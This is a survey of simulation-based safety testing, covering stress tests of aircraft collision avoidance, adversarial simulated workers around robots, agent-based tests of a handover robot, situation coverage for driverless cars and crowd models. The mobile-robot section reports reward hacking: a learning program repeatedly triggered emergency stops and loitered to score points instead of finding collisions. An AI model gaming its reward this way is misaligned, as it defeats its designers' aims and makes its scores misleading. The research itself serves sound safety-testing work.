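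Lee and colleagues attach a likelihood to each failure they describe. The likelihood is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the mistimed altitude crossing and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the three-aircraft coordination fault. These values are probability densities, because turn rates and vertical speeds vary continuously and any exact sequence of them has probability zero. The densities are useful only for ranking similar sequences, and multiplying one by the number of flights in a year does not give a number of accidents.

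### Failures of one system but not the other

A new system can be safer than the old one overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. They call this *differential* adaptive stress testing. The program receives the bonus if the ACAS X aircraft nearly collide and a penalty of the same size if the TCAS aircraft do. Its reward is also higher when the ACAS X aircraft pass close together and the TCAS aircraft pass far apart. The log-probabilities of both runs count toward the reward as before.

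The researchers searched 2,700 starting positions with a later ACAS Xa prototype and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. They came from only ten starting positions, so many were variations on the same encounter.

Some of these failures occurred because ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. Alerting later spares pilots unnecessary advisories, and in the FAA's simulations ACAS X alerted about half as often. But if an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast, a late advisory may leave too little time to level off. In one example, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second (4,800 feet per minute). In the same encounter, TCAS warned both aircraft earlier and kept them apart. That climb rate is close to the encounter model's limit of 5,000 feet per minute, so the search was near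 the edge of what the radar data could support.

The reverse search, for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, produced 39 near-collisions from 22 starting positions. In one of them, two aircraft approached almost head-on and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude. The advisories brought them back towards each other. TCAS then reversed its instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots obeyed. They then crossed a third time and came within the near-collision limits. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the searches favoured ACAS X, as ordinary random simulations had. The random simulations are much better evidence of which system is safer, since they sample encounters in proportion to their modelled frequency. The differential search is more useful for showing the developers where ACAS X does worse than TCAS.

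### A simulated worker in a robot cell

Moss and colleagues have since adapted the method to software that predicts an airliner's path from its flight plan. The software needs the complete plan to produce a path, so they treated each waypoint as a step but tested the software only once the plan was complete. They report that the search found more failures, and more probable ones, than random simulation did. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out the same formulation for ships, with a program that selects disturbances to challenge a ship's systems.

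Factories pose a different problem because the actor is a person who can reach, lean and walk round a barrier. Robot arms used to work behind fences, but many now share space with workers and rely on sensors to slow or stop the arms. A *laser scanner* sweeps an area of floor and signals when someone enters it, and a *light curtain* does the same across an opening. If an engineer makes the scanned area too narrow, a worker may reach the arm before it has stopped.

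Huck, Ledermann and Kröger put a simulated worker into a model of such a cell and used Lee and colleagues' tree search to control the worker (*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, 2020; also published in *In Compliance Magazine*, 2020). The worker could walk forward or make one of four turns while holding the upper body in one of six positions, which gave 30 possible actions. Each action lasted 0.2 seconds, and each attempt consisted of eight actions. The researchers left out arm movements, which would have made the search enormous, and instead calculated whether the robot was within the worker's reach.

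The researchers measured danger by a safety index, (d² + 1) × e⁻ᵛ, where d is the distance in metres between worker and robot and v is the speed of the robot's fastest joint in metres per second. The program's reward was the inverse of this index. With the worker one metre away, the reward is 0.5 if the robot is stationary and about 1.36 if its fastest joint is moving at 1 metre per second. The reward contained no probability term because they wanted to find hazards however unlikely the behaviour that led to them.

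Huck and colleagues then planted a flaw in each of three versions of the cell: a narrow scanner field, a robot elbow too near the light curtain and a missing piece of fence. A random search, limited to 200 attempts per run, found the flaw in 14 of 30 runs. Two variants of the tree search found it in 28 and 29 runs.

### Six workplaces and two laser-scanner zones

The next study, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger's *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), used a more realistic measure of danger, the potential force of a collision divided by the limit for the body part involved. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, and allow less force on the head than on an arm. A ratio above one at the moment of contact counts as unsafe. If the worker and robot are close but not touching, the program estimates the force of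 a collision and reduces it according to the distance between them.

The worker could now also stand still, which raised the number of actions to 36 and the number of possible eight-action sequences to 2.8 trillion. People who had not developed the method designed six workplaces, so that the researchers would not make the hazards too easy to find. Each workplace had a deliberate flaw. Each search ran ten times per workplace, with up to 320 attempts per run.

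| Flaw in the workplace | Tree search: average attempts | Tree search: runs that missed it | Random search: average attempts | Random search: runs that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in a barrier is too near the robot's path | 16.3 | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
| Sensor mat leaves the sides of the cell uncovered | 131.6 | 1 | 203.4 | 4 |
| Robot slows down but can still hit the head too hard | 83.1 | 0 | 115.8 | 1 |
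| Robot sticks out near the light curtain before stopping | 14.9 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Two robots each stop only for their own scanner zone | 69.4 | 0 | 174.3 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 |

In the workplace with two scanner zones, a worker who entered one zone stopped only that zone's robot. The simulated worker learned to stand in one zone and reach across to the other robot, which was still running. Each scanner worked as designed, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the hazard.

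The tree search's single miss shows a weakness of rewarding danger. The simulated worker avoided the sensor mat, reached round the fence and touched the robot, but the force stayed below the limit. The reward for this near-success was high enough that the program kept returning to it and never found the more violent collision nearby.

Some of the hazards may also be artificial. The simplified human model could not give a reliable impact direction, so Huck and colleagues used only the robot's speed. A robot arm moving away from the worker could therefore count as dangerous. They rely on a person to replay each case and decide whether it could happen in a real workplace.

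### Mistakes in the order of work

Workers rarely try to touch a robot, but they forget steps and do things in the wrong order. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) modelled a worker who fetches a part for a robot while an automated vehicle takes the finished parts away. The correct sequence has six steps: walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down and wait for the vehicle to return. Each step could be any of four actions, so there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences. A program removed those that could not happen, such as putting down a part before picking one up, and left 266.

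The researchers first simulated the sequences nearest to the correct one, measured by the number of basic errors needed to turn the correct sequence into another. A basic error is omitting an action, adding one, replacing one or swapping two neighbouring actions. The search then took the most dangerous sequences and varied the worker's walking speed and where the worker put the part.

The number of errors replaces the probability term, on the reasoning that a worker is less likely to make three mistakes in a cycle than one. This substitute is crude because it counts all mistakes equally, even though a worker in a hurry may often skip a wait and almost never forget the part.

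With 500 simulation runs, the best version of this search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, against 26.7 for random choice. With 300 runs, it found no more than random choice did (16.9 against 17.2). However, its hazardous sequences were closer to correct behaviour, with an average of 2.6 errors instead of 3.0. Both methods drew only from the 266 possible sequences, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing the impossible ones helped.

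### A mobile robot and a misleading reward

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested the control software of a mobile robot that carries parts across a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the workers, and the controller predicts where they will walk. If a worker enters the fields of the robot's laser scanners, an emergency stop overrides the controller. The simulated worker could walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and turn at up to 90 degrees per second. It learned to approach through a gap between the scanner fields, so the robot hit it without triggering the emergency stop.

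The researchers tried three starting positions and three scanner settings (no scanner, a 1.25-metre field and a 2-metre field). Each test run allowed up to 20,000 attempts. At first they added up the danger over each attempt. A collision earned between 100 and 200 points and ended the attempt, while each step near the moving robot earned up to one point.

With this reward, the worker learned to do something useless. It walked in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, stepped away so the robot could restart, and repeated this until time ran out. Computer scientists call it *reward hacking* when a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Huck and colleagues first tried ending any attempt in which the worker stayed in the scanner field for long without a collision, but this only reduced the problem. They then rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each attempt.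 The loitering disappeared, and in the slowest case the average computing time fell from nearly 78 hours to 35.

The program caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons with the revised reward, and in 19 with the original reward. The researchers stopped the random worker from walking into walls, which gave it some advantage.

The program with the revised reward found more collisions than random movement, but only slightly more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions by features such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered, which gave eight or nine possible kinds per situation. Across the nine situations, the program found 62 of the 78 possible kinds, and random movement found 59. This advantage is small for an engineer who needs only one example of each fault. But the program also found more examples of each kind, which makes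 it less likely to miss one by chance.

### Can a determined actor always cause a collision?

Anyone who tries hard enough can collide with almost any moving machine. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. A search program that finds such a crash, or a thousand like it, reveals nothing about the software of the car that was hit.

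This objection is more or less serious depending on what the designers have promised. The cell in the 2020 study was meant to make contact with a moving robot impossible, whatever the worker did. A worker who tries hard to reach the robot is therefore a fair test, and any success is a fault in the cell. It also made sense to ignore how probable the worker's behaviour was. A car on an open road or a mobile robot on a shared factory floor can't offer the same protection, so their testers need some way to set aside cases where contact was unavoidable.

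Lee and colleagues do this with the probability term, which scores likely failures higher than bizarre ones. But the term only ranks failures, so if every possible failure is bizarre, the program will still return the least bizarre one. Mistakes in the behaviour model also distort the ranking. The pilots' sudden accelerations towards another aircraft were less likely than their scores indicated, because the model did not account for the traffic alerts that real pilots receive.

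Limits on movement are simpler. The worker in the six workplaces walks at 1.6 metres per second, the approach speed used in a safety standard for positioning sensors. This keeps the program from simulating impossibly fast workers, but it also excludes real workers who run. An attempt of eight actions lasts only 1.6 seconds, in which the worker can walk about two and a half metres, so a hazard that requires a longer approach will appear only if the tester starts the worker in the right place.

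The mobile-robot study also excluded collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since the researchers did not regard these as faults of the robot. Both exclusions are sensible for most purposes, but the second could hide a real fault. A robot that brakes hard for no reason in front of a worker may still be moving slowly when the worker walks into it, so the collision would not be counted.

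Differential testing is a better check on whether a collision was avoidable. If TCAS kept two aircraft apart from the same starting position and ACAS X did not, the collision could have been avoided. The comparison isn't exact, because once the two systems give different advisories, the aircraft are in different states and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. The starting position may also be unrealistic. In one of the 28 near-collisions, the aircraft began heading away from each other while turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues could not say how they would have got into that position.

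## Purposeful actors against random ones in robot and car tests

The simulated workers in the robot cells earned a reward for danger. Such a search can keep returning to a danger it has already found, and it cannot target dangers that its reward doesn't measure. Two British research groups have tried other ways to improve on random tests. Engineers in Bristol gave simulated people ordinary goals, such as collecting four table legs from a robot, because a person with a goal may draw the robot into situations that a person acting at random never reaches. They reported clear gains over random tests. Researchers at the University of York steered their tests towards situations that earlier tests had missed, and found a very slight gain in one study and none in a later one.

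### A person who wants table legs

A *belief-desire-intention agent* is a software agent that chooses plans based on its beliefs, which are what it takes to be true, and its desires, which are its goals. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed this scheme as a model of human practical reasoning. A programmer writes a library of plans and gives each one a condition. When the agent acquires a new belief or goal, it carries out a plan whose condition now holds. Carrying out that plan can create more beliefs and goals, so a single event may set off a long series of actions in a sensible order.

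Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, applied the scheme to BERT2, a humanoid torso with arms that helps a person assemble a table by handing over its four legs. The person asks aloud for a leg. The robot picks one up, holds it out and gives a signal, and the person says that they are ready. The robot then checks whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. It should let go only if all three sensors read "ready", which is one of eight possible combinations. People can get bored and abandon the task, so the robot stops waiting after a set time.

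The researchers modelled the human, the sensors and the robot's control code as agents, and added a *verification agent* that plants beliefs in the others. In their example, it gives the human agent the belief "leg2", which triggers a plan to ask the robot agent for a leg. The robot agent repeats a plan called "waiting" until this request gives it the belief "leg", which triggers a plan to fetch one. Other planted beliefs determine where the human looks and whether they get bored. A program records what all the agents do, deletes the robot's part and keeps the rest as a test.

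*Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) describes a verification agent that has 38 beliefs to choose from. Four set the number of legs, two set whether the human gets bored, and 32 set the sensor readings (eight combinations for each of four legs). The agent can plant any subset of these beliefs, so there are 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) possibilities. Most are useless because the handover needs particular actions in a particular order.

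The recorded sequence is only an outline, so a second program fills in the details. It turns "look at the leg" into a head position and angle chosen at random from a permitted range, and "wait for the signal" into a wait of up to 60 seconds. A simulated human then acts out the test in a three-dimensional simulator, where BERT2 runs its real control code.

The agents therefore do all their reasoning before the simulation starts. If the real code does something the robot agent did not, the simulated human still follows the script. A real person whose plan had just failed might instead snatch at the leg or walk round the robot.

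### Three ways of testing the same handover

Random tests were a poor comparison in the first study. The researchers ran only 30, and the human never asked for a leg in any of them, so three of the four requirements were never checked. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) made a fairer comparison, with 160 tests from each of three methods. The random method strung together human actions in sequences of random length, and the other two used belief-desire-intention agents and model checking.

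In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. An engineer writes a property in formal logic, such as "the robot reaches a given place within a minute", and the program returns a sequence of events that makes it true. The researchers wrote 91 properties for BERT2 and turned the resulting sequences into tests, again by deleting the robot's part.

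The agents' tests quickly executed 92% of the lines of the control code, the most that any test could reach. The researchers also counted combinations of human and robot behaviour, sorted into 14 groups such as "the human asks for three legs and gets bored, and the robot times out at least once". Tests generated by agents and by model checking covered all 14 groups, while random tests covered 11.

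The gap widened as the task got longer. With the random human, all three sensors read "ready" in 14 tests after a request for one leg, in two after a request for two legs, and in none after a request for three or four. With the agents, the numbers for one to four legs were 9, 5, 12 and 24. A random human can therefore manage a single handover but rarely cooperates long enough to test a whole table.

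The results for violations are less clear. The table shows how many of the 160 tests from each method broke each requirement. It omits two requirements that no test broke, one on the speed of the robot's joints and one that the robot must always eventually discard or release a leg.

| Requirement | Random | Model checking | Belief-desire-intention agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard or release the leg within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
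| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep the leg if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 | 2 | 4 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only the agents' tests broke the requirement to keep the leg. But this happened in just two of 160 tests, which is weak evidence. If model checking had the same underlying violation rate of 1.25%, it would still find none in 160 independent tests about 13% of the time. The researchers also attribute the violations in the first three rows to the robot sometimes taking too long to decide, a delay that random tests had already exposed four times. If that explanation is right, the agents broke more requirements but didn't uncover a problem that the random tests had missed.

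Random tests were by far the best at making the robot close its hand too near the person, which broke one of only two safety requirements on the list. The robot broke this requirement in 31 of the 64 random tests that checked it, compared with 4 of 83 agent-based tests and 2 of 130 model-checking tests. The researchers don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a cooperative human puts out a hand when the robot is ready for it, while a random one may do so at any moment. If so, the same cooperative behaviour that helped the agents complete the handover also made them less likely to trigger this violation.

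### The robot and the dog

The home-care test used a TIAGo robot in a simulated flat with a small dog. On request, the robot brings food to the table, clears the table, or checks the fridge door or the taps. It should stop if its laser scanner detects anything within 20 centimetres, and the dog agent can choose whether to collide with it. After a collision, the robot falls over, can't get up and fails every remaining task.

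Each method supplied 50 tests, and the robot broke all four requirements under each method. It stayed put for too long in 36 random tests, 46 from model checking and 38 from the agents. It exceeded its speed limit in 11, 19 and 8 tests respectively, because nothing in the code that moves its base enforced the limit. All three methods reached every group of combined behaviours. The agents' tests executed the most code, 86% of the lines, though the random tests were ahead at first.

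This robot needs much less cooperation than BERT2 does. It starts moving after one valid request, and the dog can then knock it over whether or not the person has a sensible plan, so purposeful behaviour adds little.

One of the Bristol arguments for agents is that they take less work than model checking. A roboticist needed about 6 hours to model the table task with agents and 10.5 hours to model it for the model checker. For the home-care task the times were 3 and 5.5 hours, while random tests need neither kind of model. These times are for one person working on small programs, each with only about 265 lines of control code.

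### Choosing which beliefs to plant

In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation*, Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the agents' beliefs: by hand, at random within six groups of beliefs, and by reinforcement learning. The learning program gained 100 points when a set of beliefs made an agent use as many of its plans as possible, and lost 100 when coverage was poor. It settled on its choices after about 300 attempts, which took three hours. A fourth set of tests used random sequences of commands and no agents.

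| How the researchers produced the tests | Tests | Tests that checked whether the robot releases the leg to a ready person | Tests in which the hand closed too near the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 (66%) | 12 (9%) |
| Beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 (7%) | 10 (10%) |
| Beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 (18%) | 11 (8%) |
| Random commands, no agents | 100 | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |

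The researchers conclude that learning clearly outperforms existing methods in coverage, variety and automation. Learning guided by coverage saved them from choosing beliefs by hand, and brought the robot to the point of releasing a leg more often than random beliefs did. But the robot violated the hand-closing requirement no more often in the learned tests than in tests with random beliefs. The only other violation in the experiment was a late release of a leg, in one of the tests chosen by hand.

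### Pedestrians who wait for the car

Pipe and Eder later worked with Chance and colleagues on a study of simulated pedestrians that used the same agent software. The researchers compared four rules for the pedestrians' behaviour by how often each produced a useful run, in which someone stepped out while the car could still have stopped. The table gives the results with three pedestrians on the pavements.

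| Rule for each pedestrian | Useful runs | Agent computing time per useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Random: stand still or step in any direction | 42.7% | 0.09 s |
| Constrained random: walk along the pavement and cross at a random moment | 56.0% | 0.08 s |
| Proximity: walk along the pavement and cross when the car is near | 85.5% | 0.37 s |
| Election: as for proximity, but only the pedestrian nearest the car crosses | 71.7% | 0.49 s |

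"Near" meant within 15 grid squares, or 22.5 metres, counted along rows and columns. Proximity did better than election because it let several pedestrians try to reach the zone, while election allowed only one attempt. With a single pedestrian, both rules produced more than twice as many useful runs as random movement. The advantage shrank as the researchers added pedestrians, up to 20, because with more people moving around, one of them was likely to be in the zone anyway.

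The rules that respond to the car took four to five times as much computing time as random movement. However, random pedestrians need about 2.3 runs for each useful one, while proximity pedestrians need about 1.2. In a detailed simulator, where one run of a car's full software may take minutes, halving the number of runs would save far more time than the fraction of a second that agent reasoning adds.

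Since the car never braked or turned, these percentages measure how well each rule generates tests and not how safe a car is.

Chance and colleagues also argue that the directed pedestrians behaved more naturally. They measured this with a score that deducted one point for each step of simulated time, deducted five more if the pedestrian spent that step in the road, and added 100 for entering the zone. The score favours pedestrians who stay on the pavement until they cross, but it involves no comparison with real people. Most people who see a car 20 metres away let it pass, though someone who misjudges its speed might step out. These pedestrians step out because the car is near. They serve the tester's purpose, which makes them closer to adversarial actors than to people with errands of their own.

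### Five hundred random situations

The York work began with actors that had hardly any purpose. Arnold and Alexander (2013), in *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, borrowed a technique that video-game designers use to create landscapes automatically. Their program turned random noise into a map of open and blocked ground that resembled a cave, a neighbourhood or a rocky desert, depending on the settings. The program then placed the robot under test on the map with a route to follow, along with up to five other robots as moving obstacles. These followed fixed routes with their collision avoidance switched off.

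The robot under test was a simulated four-wheeled Pioneer 3-AT with a laser scanner that covered the 180 degrees in front of it. It steered by *smoothed nearness diagrams*, a method of avoiding obstacles that robotics researchers often use. The researchers ran 500 situations, each of which typically lasted about ten minutes in simulated time. A monitor gave penalty points for unwanted events, such as 10 points when two robots came too close and another point for every second they stayed there. The average score was 61. Arnold and Alexander analysed the three highest-scoring runs in depth, and all three involved collisions with an obstacle robot:

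- In the run that scored 3,064, the robot rounded a corner and hit an obstacle robot outside its field of view. It still couldn't see the obstacle afterwards, so it kept pushing.
- In the run that scored 1,574, the two robots started close together on routes that crossed. There was room to pass, but the robot under test kept switching between left and right and hit the other one repeatedly.
- In the run that scored 988, the robot saw the obstacle coming and could have escaped at full speed. Its steering method slows down near obstacles, so it stayed in the way.

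Arnold and Alexander consider the lowest-scoring of these runs perhaps the most interesting. It exposes a weakness in the steering method, which treats slowing down as cautious even when the obstacle is approaching the robot. The run ranked third by score because a robot that keeps pushing collects more penalties than one that collides and stops.

The ranking was still useful for sorting runs. The researchers checked ten others from the top 50, and all contained accidents or abnormal behaviour. They also checked a tenth of the 227 runs that scored below ten points and agreed with the low scores. The study shows that obstacles with no goals beyond a fixed route can expose a flaw in an established design. It did not compare the method with any other, so it can't show that the method finds more than a simpler one would.

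### Ticking off situations

A random generator may keep producing the same sort of situation. *Situation coverage* measures how much of the range of external situations a set of tests has exercised, so that testers can see what is missing. Alexander and colleagues illustrate it with a driverless car at road junctions. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east and west, there are 15 possible shapes, counting a dead end as a junction with one road. If the car must meet each of four types of road user (cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians) at each shape of junction, there are 15 × 4, or 60, combinations to test.

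Each box relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which here means that the car will fail in the same way in every situation within the box. Alexander and colleagues give an example in which this is false. Suppose the car's software ignores the length of other vehicles. At a T-junction, the car may time its turn to coincide with a lorry's, although the lorry takes longer to clear the junction and its back wheels may swing out. The collision happens only if the two vehicles arrive from particular directions at particular times. The boxes record neither, so a tester could tick all 60 without seeing the collision.

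Situation coverage also depends on when the tester counts a situation as covered. The easier method is to inspect the map before the run and count "lorry at a T-junction" if the map contains both, even though the lorry may never reach the junction. The stronger method is to watch the run and count the situation only when the car has dealt with a lorry at a T-junction. In 2015, Alexander and colleagues expected studies to confirm that tests guided by situation coverage would find faults at a reasonable cost.

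### Planted faults and a very slight advantage

Hawkins and Alexander tested this expectation in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019). Their car searched a network of straight roads for a target while avoiding parked and moving cars. The moving cars chose at random whether to turn at junctions. The researchers planted seven faults in the car's software, one at a time. One fault, for example, halved the distance at which the car could see road markings.

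Three distances described each map: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the previous junction, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 216 boxes. The program generated maps at random and ran a map only if its box was still empty. From 20,000 candidate maps, it filled about 170 boxes, or 80%. Purely random testing, given the same computing time, ran 218 maps and filled about 78 boxes, or 36%.

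Both methods found all seven faults. Coverage-guided testing revealed an average of 5.05 faults per map, and random testing revealed 4.50. Random testing ran more maps in the same time, so multiplying the averages gives about 980 fault detections for random testing and 860 for guided testing. The researchers describe the advantage of situation coverage as very slight and not practically significant. In further experiments, they found only a weak correlation between the coverage a set of maps achieved and the share of runs that revealed a fault.

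Hawkins and Alexander attribute much of this to the car, which was so unreliable that about a third of runs included an accident even without a planted fault. They therefore had to pick faults that were easy to trigger, because the effects of subtler ones would have been lost among the car's other accidents. Random testing found these easy faults without help. A run could also count as having detected a planted fault when something else had caused the accident. Guided maps involved longer journeys, which gave the car more time to have accidents of every kind, so distance may partly explain even the slight advantage per map.

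The choice of boxes may have mattered as much. The researchers picked the three distances mostly for convenience, and none of them describes how another car behaves. They also measured the distances on the map before the run, which is the weaker way of filling boxes. Filling 80% of boxes like these doesn't guarantee that the car faced much variety on the road.

### Subtler faults, and no advantage

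Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, studied the same question in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. They built on an earlier York experiment by Zaid Tahir and Alexander, in which a car with one camera met another vehicle at a T-junction in varying weather. The guided generator favoured the conditions it had used least. Tahir and Alexander had found that random generation revealed more failures than guided generation. Proma and Alexander suspected that the planted faults had been too easy to find, so they made them milder.

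The car normally registers another vehicle when its image-recognition software reports at least 70% confidence. Tahir had raised this threshold to 95%, which makes the car miss many vehicles. Proma and Alexander lowered it to 80%. They also relaxed his braking limits, so the car brakes for vehicles farther away and farther from the centre of the image.

Random generation again revealed more failures, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. But the result is noisy. With one planted fault, the guided tests produced fewer failures than with none, which the researchers suggest may be due to the car's simple software and single camera. Counting failures also puts the guided method at a disadvantage, because that method avoids repeating conditions. If a random generator happens to repeat one bad combination of rain and traffic, each resulting failure adds to its count, though an engineer learns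 little from the later ones.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement arises because the groups counted different things. The strongest Bristol results measure reach, meaning how much code the tests executed, how many combinations of behaviour they produced and how often a pedestrian entered a zone, while the York results on planted faults count failures. Guided testing in York also improved reach, from 36% of boxes to 80%, but did not find more faults. In Bristol, random tests exposed both problems the researchers identified in BERT2's code, and exposed the more dangerous one more often than any other method did.

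The two groups also tested different ideas. A goal changes what an actor does during a test, while steering by coverage changes which tests the researchers run. The Bristol experiment on choosing beliefs separates these effects because it used the same agents with random and with learned beliefs. Learning increased coverage but not violations, which agrees with the York results. Giving the agents goals had a larger effect. Even with random beliefs, they checked the hand-closing requirement in 99 of 100 tests, compared with 36 of 100 for random commands. None of the York studies gave the other robots or cars a goal that involved the system under test, so they provide no evidence against purposeful actors.

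"Random" also meant different things in Bristol and York. The random human in Bristol often failed to start the task. In 62 of the 160 tests for BERT2, the human asked for no leg or got bored, and the robot timed out each time. The York generators produced only workable situations, with connected roads, a reachable target and other vehicles already moving. A car driving through traffic meets other vehicles without anyone's cooperation, as TIAGo met the dog. Random tests compare much better with purposeful ones when every run exercises the system under test.

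Purpose and steering should therefore help most with faults that appear only after a particular sequence of events. There is a hint of this in York's figures. Guided testing detected five of Hawkins and Alexander's seven faults in 3 to 6 percentage points more runs than random testing did. For the other two, which took effect only when the car was overtaking, the difference was 16 points. Hawkins and Alexander proposed repeating the experiment with a more reliable car and with faults that depend on several conditions or on a specific sequence of events. The later CARLA study doesn't settle the matter, because a recognition threshold of 80% is a weaker fault than one of 95%, but both can take effect whenever another vehicle is in view.

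The table task would suit such an experiment. Suppose BERT2 had a fault that appeared only when the sensors read "ready" for someone who had asked for three or four legs. None of the 160 random tests reached that point, but 36 of the agents' tests did.

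## Simulated crowds around mobile robots

A robot crossing a station concourse has to deal with dozens of people who are also avoiding one another. A man who steps aside for a suitcase may step into the robot's path, and the woman behind him may then stop or swerve. Testers need a model of how crowds move to reproduce such chains of reactions. Aroor (2018) pointed out in *MengeROS* that most simulators offered realistic crowds or realistic robots, but not both. MengeROS connected an existing crowd simulator to ROS, a widely used software system for robots. Most robot simulators since then have moved their simulated people with the social force model or ORCA, two older sets of rules.

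### Social forces

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described pedestrians as if forces were pushing them about. The forces aren't physical. They represent a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. A pedestrian's acceleration is

(v⁰e − v)/τ + repulsion from each other person + repulsion from each wall + random fluctuations.

The first term drives the pedestrian towards the goal, which lies in direction e. The pedestrian's preferred speed is v⁰, the current velocity is v, and τ is the time the pedestrian takes to correct a difference between the preferred and current velocities, which Helbing and Molnár set at 0.5 seconds. Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance. For a person standing still, it is (V/σ)exp(−r/σ), where r is the distance between the two people's centres, V is 2.1 m²/s² and σ is 0.3 metres. Walls repel in the same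 way, more strongly but over a shorter range. The model can also include attraction, for example to friends or shop windows.

Suppose a pedestrian who prefers to walk at 1.34 metres per second has slowed to 1 metre per second, and someone is standing directly ahead. The drive towards the goal is (1.34 − 1)/0.5, or 0.68 m/s². When the two are 1 metre apart, the repulsion is 7 × e^(−3.33), or 0.25 m/s², so the pedestrian still accelerates at 0.43 m/s². At half a metre, the repulsion is 7 × e^(−1.67), or 1.32 m/s², so the pedestrian decelerates at 0.64 m/s².

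A walking person repels from farther away than a standing one, because the model includes the ground that person will cover in the next two seconds. A person approaching at 1.34 m/s repels with an acceleration of 0.45 m/s² at 3 metres, more than a standing person does at 1 metre.

Helbing and Molnár simulated two-way traffic on a walkway 10 metres wide, and the pedestrians sorted themselves into about four lanes. At a narrow door, people going in opposite directions took turns passing through in bursts. Both patterns occur in real crowds, and both are emergent, since the model has no rule for forming lanes or taking turns.

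The researchers left random fluctuations out of these simulations. They intended the model for ordinary walking, which they regarded as a routine situation where people react almost automatically, and suggested a different kind of model for complex or new situations. Meeting a robot is still new to many people, so a robot test may apply the social force model outside the conditions it was designed for.

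### ORCA, or half the avoidance each

The other standard model is *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011. It treats people as circles on a plane and works directly with their velocities. For each pair of people, a program repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. It finds every relative velocity that would bring the two circles into contact within a set time.
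2. If the present relative velocity is one of these, it finds the smallest change that would prevent the contact.
3. It makes each person responsible for half of that change.

If two people are walking straight at each other and their relative velocity has to shift sideways by 0.4 metres per second, each moves aside at 0.2 metres per second. They don't need to communicate, because each assumes the other will do the same. In a crowd, every neighbour rules out some of a person's possible velocities, and the person takes the remaining velocity closest to the preferred one.

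The method works badly when only one of the two follows it. That person makes half the necessary change, finds at the next step that they are still on course for a collision, and makes half of the remaining change, while the gap keeps closing. The method can also fail when everyone follows it, because in a dense crowd the neighbours may rule out every velocity. A robot steered by ORCA may then stop and stay there, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

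Researchers use each model both to move the simulated people and to steer the robot under test. Below, "ORCA robot" means a robot that ORCA steers, whatever rules the people follow.

### Panic at the exit

In the 1995 model, people keep apart and never touch. *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, 2000) added physical contact. Touching bodies resist compression, and friction slows them as they slide past each other. People in a hurry have a higher preferred speed, and people in a panic may also copy the direction of those nearby, much as simulated birds do under flocking rules.

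These people are boundedly rational rather than irrational. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics*, a 2013 account of such simulations, states that the model does not assume people in a panic become ruthless or asocial. Each person just wants to get out, and their combined movements cause the blockage.

The published values show how clogging arises. A stationary person who weighs 80 kilograms and wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second pushes forward with 80 × 1.5/0.5, or 240 newtons. The force keeping two people apart reaches 2,000 newtons at the moment they touch, so one person's push isn't enough to bring them into contact. In a queue the pushes add up, and nine people together can overcome this force. If everyone wants to run at 5 metres per second, three can. Once people are pressed together, friction holds them back. When two bodies are compressed by a centimetre, sliding past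 each other at only 0.1 metres per second produces 240 newtons of friction, as much as the first person's entire push. People jam into an arch across the doorway, the arch breaks and lets a group through, and then another arch forms.

Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room through a door one metre wide. The room emptied sooner as people's preferred speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second, but took longer to empty as it rose further, which they call the "faster-is-slower" effect. Delays can make people impatient, which raises their preferred speed and causes more delay. At preferred speeds above about 5 metres per second, the pressure of the crowd injured some people, who then obstructed the others.

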